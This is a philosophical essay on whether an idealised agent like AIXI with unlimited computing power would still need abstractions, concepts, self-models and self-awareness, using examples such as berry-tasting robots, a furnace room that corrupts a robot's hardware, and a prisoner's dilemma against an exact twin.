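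If there is no limit on the information an agent can use, the vet has no reason to treat different illnesses alike, since doing so loses a tenth of a point. The animal flees from cats of every size, so it gains nothing by either distinguishing their sizes or ignoring them. An agent without this limit would therefore drop groupings that reduce its reward, but could keep or drop those that don't.

But unlimited computing power doesn't give an agent access to all information. Genewein and colleagues point out that noisy sensors, rather than a lack of computing power, may limit an agent's capacity. If the vet's only instrument showed only which organ was affected, AIXI in the vet's place would also have to give the same drug for both lung illnesses. It could still represent the two illnesses as separate hypotheses, but this wouldn't help it choose a drug.

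### Leaving obstacles out

People also simplify a problem before they plan a solution. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of moving a coffee table across a living room. Someone can plan this more easily if they ignore the couch, but they may then back into it. In the paper's model, the value of a simplified representation is how well the resulting plan works in the real room, minus the number of causes and effects the person has to consider.

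In the first experiment to test the model, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles. Everyone could see the whole maze, so missing information could not explain differences in what they noticed. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their average ratings tended to be higher for obstacles that were worth considering according to the model.

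People might simply remember obstacles close to their route, so the researchers designed mazes in which some distant obstacles mattered for choosing the route. Another 78 people studied these mazes before the obstacles disappeared, then moved the dot from memory. Afterwards, they saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model predicted how accurate and how confident they were.

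Two further groups helped to rule out other explanations. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along routes that earlier participants had taken. Even after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, the model still helped to predict what the planners remembered. Ho and colleagues later extended the model to allow people to change their representation while planning, and fitted its noise settings to data from 825 people. For the redesigned mazes, the extended model explained 87% of the variation between obstacles in how accurately people recalled them. But for the original mazes, when people had to hover over hidden obstacles to reveal them, it explained only 30% of the variation in how long they hovered.

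The experiments provide good evidence that people leave out details that don't matter for their plans. They don't explain how people know which details to leave out before planning, and Ho and colleagues leave that question for later work. Ignoring an obstacle is also different from having a concept of obstacles, although both simplify a person's picture of the world. An unlimited agent loses nothing by considering an obstacle, so it has no reason to leave out any of the seven.

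### Berries the agent has never tasted

*The Value of Abstraction*, a review of research on learning and decision-making, distinguishes between using abstractions to simplify computation and using them to guide exploration and generalisation. An agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need simpler computations, but it still has to generalise from what it has observed.

Suppose a robot gets a reward for every sweet berry it delivers. Each berry is either red or white, and either has or lacks each of ten other features, such as a leaf, so there are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ varieties. All the red ones are sour and all the white ones are sweet. A robot that learned about each variety separately would have to taste all 2,048.

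AIXI would need to taste far fewer berries, because it gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose a program that contains the rule about colour takes 20 bits, while one that lists the results takes 10 bits plus one more bit for each berry tasted. After ten berries, both take 20 bits. After twenty, the list takes 30 bits, so the program with the rule gets $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much weight. AIXI is then nearly certain that the next red berry will be sour, although it has tasted less than 1% of the varieties.

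Combining programs this way works well however long the robot keeps tasting. A predictor loses one bit when it gives the actual result a probability of one half, two bits when it gives it a quarter, and so on. The robot's mixture always gives the observed results at least $2^{-20}$ times the probability that the rule gives them, so its total loss can never exceed the rule's by more than 20 bits. By contrast, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any computable predictor can fall behind without limit, because a rival that takes about the same time can confidently predict the opposite. Unlimited computing power therefore helps an agent generalise, but the agent still needs to do so.

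This also supports part of Li's argument that an agent whose detailed observations never repeat has to treat some of them as equivalent before it can learn. Li counts two observations as equivalent if the agent can't distinguish them by their causes and effects. For the robot, a red berry with a leaf and a red berry without one are equivalent, because both are sour whatever it does. AIXI ends up treating them alike without having to group them first, because it compares its whole history with what each program predicts. It can therefore learn without ever seeing the same berry twice.

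The regularities AIXI finds depend on its reference machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones, on which strange rules have short programs. On a gruesome machine, the rule "the first fifty red berries are sour and the rest are sweet" might take 20 bits, while "all red berries are sour" might take 25 bits. After fifty sour red berries, both rules would fit the evidence, but AIXI would give odds of 32 to 1 that the next one would be sweet.

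If the fifty-first berry is sour, AIXI drops the strange rule. But the robot has to choose that berry before it gets this correction. It has to generalise no matter which machine it uses, but whether it generalises as we would depends on its starting assumptions.

### A program with no dogs in it

An ontology is a list of the kinds of things that exist. Hutter regards the programs that fit AIXI's history as its knowledge, and writes that "any ontology is implicit in these programs". He also mentions that program length could provide a universal measure of similarity, where two things are similar if a short program can turn a description of one into a description of the other. He doesn't work out how AIXI would use this measure.

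A program can express a concept. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of work in this area, concludes that programs are a good candidate for representing concepts in general. Concepts can also make a program shorter. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe what dogs have in common and another ten for each dog to describe how it differs. A program that describes fifty dogs separately takes 50,500 bits, while one that defines a dog once and reuses the definition takes about 1,500. AIXI would give far more weight to the shorter program, which contains a concept of a dog.

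But the shortest program might not contain a concept of a dog. If the laws of physics and the initial state of the world have a short enough description, the program could simulate every particle and compute what the agent's camera would record. Dogs would appear in the pictures without any part of the program defining them. Such a program would take far too long to run to be useful to us, but AIXI's weights don't depend on running time. Our concept of a dog is valuable partly because it saves computation by letting us predict a dog's behaviour without following its particles, and AIXI doesn't need to save computation.

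An agent may still need concepts to define its goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world. If such an agent replaces its model, its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, if an agent that wants to protect dogs adopts a model containing only particles, it has to work out which collections of particles are dogs before it can make plans. It can't determine what should count as a dog through computing power alone. AIXI avoids this problem because its goal is to maximise a number in its percepts, which have the same form whichever program is true.

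Even AIXI would also need some grasp of human concepts to deal with people. As Griffiths notes, people can't copy what they know directly into another mind, so they have to put it into words. If a farmer tells the robot that the red berries are sour, the robot can avoid tasting them, but only if it can pick out the berries the farmer would call red. It could still treat the farmer's distinction as a fact about how farmers talk, without using it in its other predictions.

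*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee two agents' internal variables can be translated into each other. Translation isn't always possible, because two models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. The bias of a bent coin can approximately satisfy the conditions. Anyone can estimate the bias from any large share of the tosses, and once they know it, the results of some tosses reveal nothing more about the others. Being a dog may be similar, since a bark, a wagging tail or a paw print can each show that a dog is there. If so, even an agent that predicted the world in a very different way could find our concept of a dog in its own model.

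### Whose concepts they are

AIXI predicts what the next berry will be like by taking a weighted sum over all the programs that still fit its observations, rather than choosing one of them. These programs can reach the same prediction in different ways. One might check whether the berry is red, while another simulates the chemistry that makes some berries both red and sour. AIXI adds up the predictions without comparing how the programs reached them, so no step in its formula picks out redness as relevant. An observer can see from AIXI's choices that it sorts berries by colour, but that is the observer's description of the result.

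Running a program that checks for redness does not show that AIXI has the concept of red, because AIXI also runs programs for every other computable way of sorting berries, such as by whether a berry is both red and among the first fifty. If running such a program were enough, AIXI would have every computable concept in its first cycle, before it had seen any berries.

We could instead say that AIXI has a concept only if its choices depend on the programs that contain that concept. To test this, we could remove every program that checks for redness and see whether the robot still delivered white berries. It would if the programs that simulate the chemistry had enough weight among those that remained, and with unlimited computing power it could still run them. A child who sorts berries by colour has no such alternatives ready, so if she could no longer tell red from white, she would bring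 home sour berries until she found another way to tell which were sweet.

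## Whether the agent would need self-awareness

A child who keeps bringing home sour berries may eventually realise that the trouble is with her eyes, and ask her brother to check the colours. Self-awareness in this practical sense includes knowing which thing in the world one is, having a model of one's own body and behaviour, and keeping track of one's own reasoning. People also use the word for conscious experience, such as what the berries taste like to the child. This is separate, because an agent could have all the practical kinds of self-knowledge and we might still not know whether it felt anything.

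Hutter says self-awareness lets an agent reason about its own thoughts, and considers it especially important for dealing with other intelligent agents. Those agents may be trying to predict what the agent will do, so it has a reason to see itself as they see it.

### Two gods who know every fact

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know this, but neither knows which of the two he is. If Lewis's story is possible, someone can know everything about what the world is like and still not know who they are in it. Thinking harder wouldn't help the gods, because they have already drawn every conclusion that follows from the facts.

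One reply is that the gods can stay ignorant only if they have no point of view. A god who saw thunderbolts leaving his own hand would know at once who he was. He could stay in doubt only if he saw nothing from where he stood, or if both gods had exactly the same experiences. The reply shows that an ordinary agent gets the knowledge the gods lack from its point of view. It doesn't refute Lewis, since such gods might still be possible.

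AIXI always has a point of view, because its hypotheses must predict what arrives at its own sensors. A program that simulates a whole world must also specify which camera in that world supplies AIXI's pictures and which motors carry out its actions. If the world contains 1,048,576 similar cameras, specifying one takes 20 bits, so each camera starts with about a millionth of the weight that AIXI would otherwise give to that world. AIXI then eliminates cameras the same way it eliminates worlds.

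Suppose AIXI looks down on two identical robots through a ceiling camera. It controls one, and the other moves left or right at random. As soon as one robot disobeys an order, AIXI knows that it controls the other. There is a one in 32 chance that it is still in doubt after five orders. If the robots stand on opposite sides of a charger, and AIXI gets a reward only when its own robot reaches the charger, AIXI has to find out which robot it controls before it can choose the right direction.

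The agent therefore needs this kind of information to get the result, however much it can compute. But AIXI can learn it without any special idea of itself, since "my orders move the robot on the left" is another regularity that its programs can contain. It can also learn much of what we would call a model of its body, such as how far its arm reaches or how fast its battery drains, in the same way it learns how a door behaves.

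### The box in the robot's chest

AIXI has trouble locating its own reasoning in the physical world. Suppose it controls a robot that has a mirror, and a box of electronics in the robot's chest carries out AIXI's calculations. AIXI can learn how much the box weighs, how hot it gets and that signals leave it just before the arm moves. But it can't consider the hypothesis that this box is choosing its actions.

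AIXI faces two obstacles to modelling itself. It is incomputable, so none of the programs it uses to model the world can exactly reproduce what it does. Those programs also take AIXI's actions as inputs, so they predict which percepts will follow an action but never the action itself. Even if a program simulated a very good approximation of AIXI inside the robot's chest, the robot's real actions would still come from outside the simulation. The scaled-down version, AIXI*tl*, is computable, but it also treats the agent as separate from everything else.

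AIXI represents death as an end to its percepts, so it could believe that crushing the box would end them. But it would treat this the same way it treats a lamp going out when someone cuts the cable. It can't represent the box as the thing that does its thinking, so it can't allow for damage that leaves the box running but makes it choose badly.

For example, suppose the robot can get to work by a detour or through a furnace room, where it collects a reward of 1. At work it has ten cycles in which to press buttons, and it already knows that each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and the right button gives nothing. But the heat of the furnace room corrupts the box, which then presses buttons at random for the rest of the day. The robot therefore collects 5 if it takes the detour and an average of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 if it goes through the furnace room. AIXI chooses the furnace room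 because it assumes that it will always press the better button, and so expects 1 + 5 = 6.

AIXI is a formula, so it can't overheat, and the damaged robot is no longer AIXI. But a robot with unlimited computing power would still need a physical computer, which could be damaged even if it were infinitely fast.

### Learning to stay out of the furnace room

Defenders of AIXI can say that it doesn't need to understand its hardware because it can learn from experience to avoid harm, just as people protected their heads long before they knew what brains do. Hutter leaves open whether an agent can learn self-preservation or must have some of it from the start, but he suggests that an AIXI robot's reward should depend partly on its battery level and the condition of its body. If overheating reduced the reward, then whatever the robot believed about its hardware, it would soon keep away from a furnace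 room.

This defence works when harm lowers the agent's reward and the agent survives and remembers the loss, but not when a danger kills without warning, because the agent can't learn from its own death. The furnace room shows that the defence can also fail when the agent survives.

Suppose the box recovers overnight. In the morning, AIXI's history shows that the robot pressed the left button about five times, getting 0.5 each time, and the right button about five times, getting nothing. Its programs predicted these rewards correctly. They didn't have to predict that the robot would press the right button, because they take its actions as inputs. AIXI therefore still expects to press the left button after going through the furnace room, and it takes the same route every day.

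Its designers could prevent this by subtracting more than 1 point whenever the robot overheats. But they would then be supplying the knowledge that heat spoils the robot's choices, which AIXI could not have learned itself, however often the robot overheated.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

We could repair this by letting the agent predict its own actions, but it is hard to give it hypotheses that include an agent as powerful as itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains the problem with two agents that each keep a list of strategies the other might be using. Suppose the first agent's best strategy is missing from the second agent's list. If we add it, the second agent's beliefs change, so its best strategy may change to one that is missing from the first agent's list. If we add that one too, the first agent's best strategy may change, and so on. We need a list that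 already contains the best strategies of agents that use that list.

Reflective oracles, which AIQI also relies on, provide such lists. Roughly, a reflective oracle can answer whether a machine that consults it will output 1 with a probability greater than some number. An ordinary oracle might determine whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do, but it would take a more powerful oracle to answer the same question about machines that consult the first one.

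A reflective oracle avoids a paradox when a machine queries it about the machine's own output, because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the query. Suppose a machine queries whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, and so would always answering no. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the machine outputs 1 half of the time. The probability is then exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

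Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, and Leike and colleagues showed a year later that some of them are limit-computable. If AIXI's hypotheses are machines with access to such an oracle, they can include worlds that contain other agents like it. But the hypotheses still take this version's own actions as outside input, so it can understand the computer that runs another agent better than the one it runs on.

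Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are embedded, meaning that each is part of the world it reasons about. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that predicts actions and percepts together, as a single sequence. After every cycle, the agent gives more weight to the universes that predicted both what it did and what it saw. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions about itself and everything else converge to the truth along the path it takes.

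That condition is hard to meet. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied an agent called joint AIXI, which also predicts actions and percepts together, but whose hypotheses don't involve an oracle. Its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and percepts. Embedded agents avoid this by using either a reflective oracle or a reflective universal inductor, a prediction method that can handle worlds containing agents that use the same method.

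An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from its history that it presses the wrong button about half of the time after being in the heat of the furnace room, because hypotheses that predict this gain weight. Whether this knowledge helps the agent depends on how it plans. The simplest embedded agent plans as Self-AIXI does, by choosing its present action and predicting its later ones. Once it has learned about the heat, it expects 3.5 from the furnace room and takes the detour.

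A second kind of embedded agent plans its whole future optimally. It also predicts its own actions, but it ignores these predictions when it plans, because it assumes it will carry out whatever plan is best. It would therefore make the same mistake as AIXI and enter the furnace room, even if its beliefs about itself were accurate.

Here a self-model helps even an agent with unlimited computing power, because it supplies information about a part of the world that the agent's reward depends on. The robot could still do without a self-model by using a lookup table. If the table listed "detour" beside every morning's history, the robot would earn its 5 points a day without predicting anything.

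### Playing against a copy of oneself

A self-model can also matter when the world contains a copy of the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the twin version, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and cares only about its own points.

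Suppose the agent thinks that its twin will make the same choice with probability $p$, whatever that choice is. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the twin's, it expects $3p$ from cooperating. From defecting it expects 1 with probability $p$ and 5 otherwise, which comes to $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$. Cooperating is better when

$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

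At $p = 0.9$, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At $p = 0.5$, it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when $p$ is above a threshold, which depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the threshold is 0.75.

An embedded agent gets its value of $p$ from the universes it considers. Suppose there are four, with these weights:

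| Universe | Weight |
|---|---|
| Both players cooperate | 0.45 |
| Both players defect | 0.45 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 |
| Only the twin cooperates | 0.05 |

Before it acts, the agent thinks its twin is as likely to cooperate as to defect. If the agent cooperates, it can rule out the two universes in which it defects. The remaining two have weights of 0.45 and 0.05, so the agent gives the twin a 90% chance of cooperating. If the agent defects, it gives the twin a 10% chance of cooperating. Neither player's choice causes the other's in any of these universes. The agent's choice is evidence about the twin only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

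For this to work, the agent must never be completely certain of its own next action. If it gave no weight to any universe in which it defected, it could not predict what would follow from defecting, so it could not compare defecting with cooperating.

The weights in the table assume that the players are alike, but there is a general reason to expect some similarity. A universe with two copies of the same agent takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits and saying "the same again" takes ten, describing twins takes 1,010 bits, while describing two unrelated agents takes 2,000. The paper on embedded agents proves that simplicity weights always create some connection between an agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about the rest of the universe, but not that this connection is strong enough to raise $p$ above 5/7 in a given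 game.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, doubt that imperfect similarity is enough. They point out that human minds are quite alike compared with all possible minds, yet people often fail to cooperate in this way. Even exact copies may behave differently after different experiences. In one of their cases, an agent is copied by mistake, and each copy wants the same scarce resource for itself. They argue that neither can then perfectly control the other, although both run the same code.

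### The causal decision theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist would defect even against an exact copy of itself. On this view, an agent should value an action by its effects, and cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Suppose the copy cooperates with fixed probability $c$. The agent then expects $3c$ from cooperating and $5c + (1-c) = 1 + 4c$ from defecting, so defecting is better by $1 + c$, whatever $c$ is. An agent that cooperates because its choice is evidence about what the copy will do is choosing the action that would be the best news rather than the one with the best effects.

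One argument for treating choices as evidence is that two agents who do so get 3 points each, while two who follow the causal theory get 1 each. The causal theorist can reply that the first pair did better only because each was lucky to face a cooperator, and either would have got 5 by defecting. Both sides agree about the payoffs and the probabilities, so an agent with unlimited computing power couldn't settle the dispute by calculating further.

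The researchers who designed the embedded agents side with the evidential theory, partly because it makes more cooperation possible and partly because it fits the way current AI models estimate conditional probabilities. Neither reason answers the objection. The researchers also prove that taking similarities into account never makes the agent's predictions worse on average across the universes it considers. But a causal theorist can accept this, use the similarity to predict that the twin will defect, and defect as well.

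Playing many rounds wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. If both copies always cooperate, neither finds out what the other would have done if it had defected, so an agent can keep cooperating because of a belief it never tests.

Whichever theory is right, the agent doesn't need a self-model to cooperate with its twin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that for any embedded agent that plans optimally, one can build an ordinary agent that behaves the same way. The ordinary agent's only hypothesis about its environment consists of the embedded agent's predictions about which percepts follow which actions. It then makes the same choices without considering that it might be part of the world.

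AIXI could even learn such a hypothesis itself, because a short program can encode the rule that the other player always does what AIXI does. The rule would be wrong about what causes the other player's actions, but if AIXI played many rounds against an exact twin with the same history, the program would never make a wrong prediction.

Suppose both players have always defected so far, and AIXI considers only two programs, "the other player copies me", with weight $m$, and "the other player always defects". If ten rounds remain, AIXI can cooperate once and keep cooperating only if the other player also cooperates. It then gets 30 points if the first program is true and 9 if the second is, compared with 10 from always defecting. The trial is worthwhile if $30m + 9(1-m) > 10$, so $m$ must exceed 1/21. Its twin would reason the same way and cooperate in the same round, so AIXI's observations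 would support the first program even though it is false.

### Checking reasoning that is never wrong

People monitor their own reasoning partly to decide when to stop thinking and partly to catch mistakes. Lieder and Griffiths's work implies that an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need to limit its thinking. But it could still make mistakes, because a fast calculation can be wrong. Someone who gets one sum in twenty wrong, for unrelated reasons each time, can do each sum twice and will get it wrong both times only once in 400. An agent whose calculations are always correct would find no mistakes by repeating them.

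Monitoring wouldn't correct bad starting assumptions either. If AIXI reviewed its decision never to go right under the dogmatic weights described earlier, it would use the same weights and find every step of its reasoning correct. It lacks evidence about what happens on the right, and examining its own thoughts can't provide that.

However, an agent that never makes mistakes may still need to predict its own reasoning. For instance, the agent whose preference between 10 points and 6 points reverses can't know that it should buy a lock unless it predicts how it will weigh the two rewards later. Unlimited computing power would make this prediction easy, but the agent would still need to make it, unless it had a lookup table listing when to buy a lock.

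Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that no agent can monitor everything that goes on inside it. They define an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a model that predicts it. They claim that a process can't be aware of itself, because the awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on without end. Even if a second process monitored every process in the agent, all of these together would form one larger process, and by the same argument nothing in the agent would be aware of that larger process.

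The proof doesn't apply to an agent with unlimited computing power. The endless series is a contradiction only if resources are limited and every process uses at least some minimum amount, because then the agent would run out. Even for limited agents, the first step is doubtful. Programmers have written short programs that print their own complete text, so a finite process can contain a full description of itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy require more than a description, because their kind of awareness involves a model that is simpler than the process it predicts. But they would need a further argument to show that such a model can't cover itself.

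### A model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that self-monitoring also helps the brain control its attention. In his attention schema theory, the brain uses a simplified model of its attention to control it, much as it uses a model of the arm's position and movements to control the arm. People can use the same kind of model to work out what others are attending to, and so predict what they will do.

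AIXI has no inner attention to control, but it still has to direct its senses. Suppose the robot with two dials to read has a neck motor that ignores one order in ten, and the dials look alike. If the robot is looking at dial A and orders a turn towards dial B, there is a 10% chance that it will still be looking at A. It has to allow for this when interpreting the next reading, perhaps by checking whether the number fits what it already knows about each dial. An agent with unlimited computing power would therefore benefit from information about where its camera was pointing. AIXI could represent this as a fact about a motor, just as it represents any other machine in the room.

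AIXI could also learn to predict where people were looking, and what they would do next, without first modeling its own attention. We may find it easier to predict others by starting from ourselves, but AIXI can consider from the beginning every computable account of how people behave.

### What this leaves open about experience

Graziano also uses his theory to explain why people believe they are conscious. The brain's model of attention leaves out the neurons and signals that attention consists of, because the brain doesn't need those details to control attention. According to the theory, people who rely on this model therefore describe their attention as an inner awareness that seems to have no physical mechanism. An unlimited agent wouldn't need to simplify its model in this way. If it modelled its attention in full detail, it would lack this particular reason to believe in an inner awareness.

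But a theory of why people say they are conscious may not explain why they experience anything. Some defenders of the theory think no question remains once we have explained what people believe and say. Their critics think this leaves out the experience itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy conjecture instead that consciousness is the feeling produced by self-monitoring processes whose results reach us but which we don't monitor in turn. They don't say how to test this, or why results that arrive this way should feel like anything.

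Each practical kind of self-awareness consists of having some information and using it, so none of them settles whether the agent has feelings. We can fully explain how an embedded agent works out which robot it controls, or how it learns to avoid the furnace room, without mentioning feelings. A being may also have feelings with little or none of this self-awareness. A newborn in pain presumably feels something, although it may have little idea what its body can do and no opinion about its own reasoning.

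Hutter doubts that anyone can say anything rigorous about whether AIXI is conscious, and leaves the question to philosophers. Whether it would need to be conscious is a separate question. A lookup table copied from AIXI would earn exactly the same rewards, so consciousness is necessary for earning them only if the table is conscious too. Most people would find that hard to believe, but this doesn't show whether the calculations used to produce the table involve consciousness.
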